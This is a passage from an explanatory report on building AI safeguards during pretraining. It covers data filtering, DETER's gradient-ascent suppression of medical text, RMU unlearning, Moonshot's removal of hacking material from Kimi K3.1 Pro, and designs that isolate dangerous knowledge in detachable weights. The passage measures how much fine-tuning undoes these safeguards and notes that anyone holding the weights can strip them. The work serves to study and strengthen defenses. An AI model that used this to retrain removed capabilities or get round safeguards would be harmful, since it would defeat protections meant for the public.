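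In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second layer to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made some of the removed documents harder to predict. In simplified form, that step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

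where $\ell_{\text{med}}$ is the model's prediction loss on medical text, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens that took.

| Model size (million weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
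|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU and suppression used the same number of medical tokens, but RMU was applied after pretraining and suppression during it. In the largest model, suppression required about 20 times as much further training as filtering alone, while RMU required about 1.5 times as much. This supports acting early, although the two methods also train the model to do different things. Suppression made the largest model slightly worse at predicting general text and somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

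Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what that model saw in pretraining. It is also far below O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, but the two figures measure different things. A model can predict medical prose as well as before without having relearned the facts. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one after a much longer attack.

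### A filtered model in public use

The Chinese company Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very capable open model with roughly 3 trillion weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company cut this material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep the model's general coding skill. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that pushed the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

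*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

This is an unusually good comparison for a commercial release because one version was trained without the filtering. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model, so the released version is still far better at exploiting software than its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model was the first open one to match Mythos 5, which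 Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks for testing cyberattacks.

The effect was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because hacking depends heavily on general skill. A model that can read a large program, find errors and use software tools can work out many attacks without having studied examples, but facts about a particular virus are harder to work out.

Moonshot's figures compare the two versions as trained, so they don't show how far additional training would close the gap. The company also can't easily reverse its decision after people have downloaded the weights. AsiaOne points out that a developer is then less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than it would be with a hosted service.

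### Making the dangerous knowledge detachable

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including defenders who need it. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative: training a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small, known part of its weights. The developer can delete that part before release and keep a complete version for trusted users.

Anyone with a model's weights can remove a safeguard that sits in a separate module. Developers can instead confine harmful knowledge to a module and remove it before release, so that users would have to train the knowledge back in. How well this works depends on how completely the knowledge stays in that module, because anything that spreads to the remaining weights is released with them.

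A hosted provider can get a similar result without dividing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model on filtered data and giving only trusted customers access to a database of the missing information. The model can use facts from its prompt, which is a weakness in an open release but here lets the provider decide who gets the knowledge.
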